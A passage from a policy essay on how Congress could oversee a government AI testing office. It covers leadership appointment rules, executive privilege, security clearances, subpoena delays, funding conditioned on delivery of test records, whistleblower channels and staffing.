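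The House passed the *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* by voice vote on June 8, 2026, and the Senate received it the next day, according to LegiScan. The bill's rule for choosing the Librarian of Congress would work well for an AI testing office. Three of the four congressional leaders would have to agree to hire or fire the chief tester, so even a party that controlled both houses would need at least one leader from the other party.

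### When the President says no

A President who wants to keep something from Congress will often claim executive privilege, which protects confidential advice and discussions. The claim would be fairly strong for a director's memo advising the President whether to release a model, but much weaker for raw test scores or the log of a training run. Congress could require the enterprise to keep such records separate from advice, so that nobody could withhold a table of results because a recommendation was attached to it.

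Classification causes a different kind of delay. Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do, and so would the outside experts on a panel. The executive branch grants these clearances, so a President could hinder a new testing office by processing its applications slowly. The statute could set a deadline for clearance decisions and let the office borrow cleared specialists from GAO in the meantime.

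Subpoenas are slow when the executive branch resists them. Either house can hold an official in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it does not prosecute officials who withhold documents under a presidential claim of privilege. The House can sue instead. In 2011 it subpoenaed Justice Department records about a failed gun-trafficking investigation, and the resulting lawsuit ended in 2019. Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, received a House subpoena in April 2019 and did not answer questions until June 2021. The Senate is worse off, because the statute that lets it enforce subpoenas in court excludes most disputes with executive officials. By the time a judge ordered the release of an AI model's test results, the enterprise might have replaced that model several times.

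Congress could probably get the records faster by making funds for the next large training run available only after the enterprise delivers the previous model's test records. The condition should be delivery, which anyone can verify. If the funds depended on whether a committee was satisfied with the records, the committee would have a legislative veto.

Congress can also hear directly from employees. An engineer's warning may be the first sign that a report to Congress has left something out. Obernolte and Trahan's draft would protect AI whistleblowers from retaliation. A statute for the enterprise could expressly let its engineers take safety concerns to the committees and give them a secure way to report classified ones.

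The testing office would still need staff who could understand what it received. Frontier developers pay researchers far more than Congress pays its staff, so the office would need the atomic committee's freedom to set salaries. It could also bring in academics for a year or two. The atomic committee could borrow the commission's employees, but the testing office should not borrow engineers from the enterprise, because they would be checking their colleagues' work and would expect to return to their jobs there.
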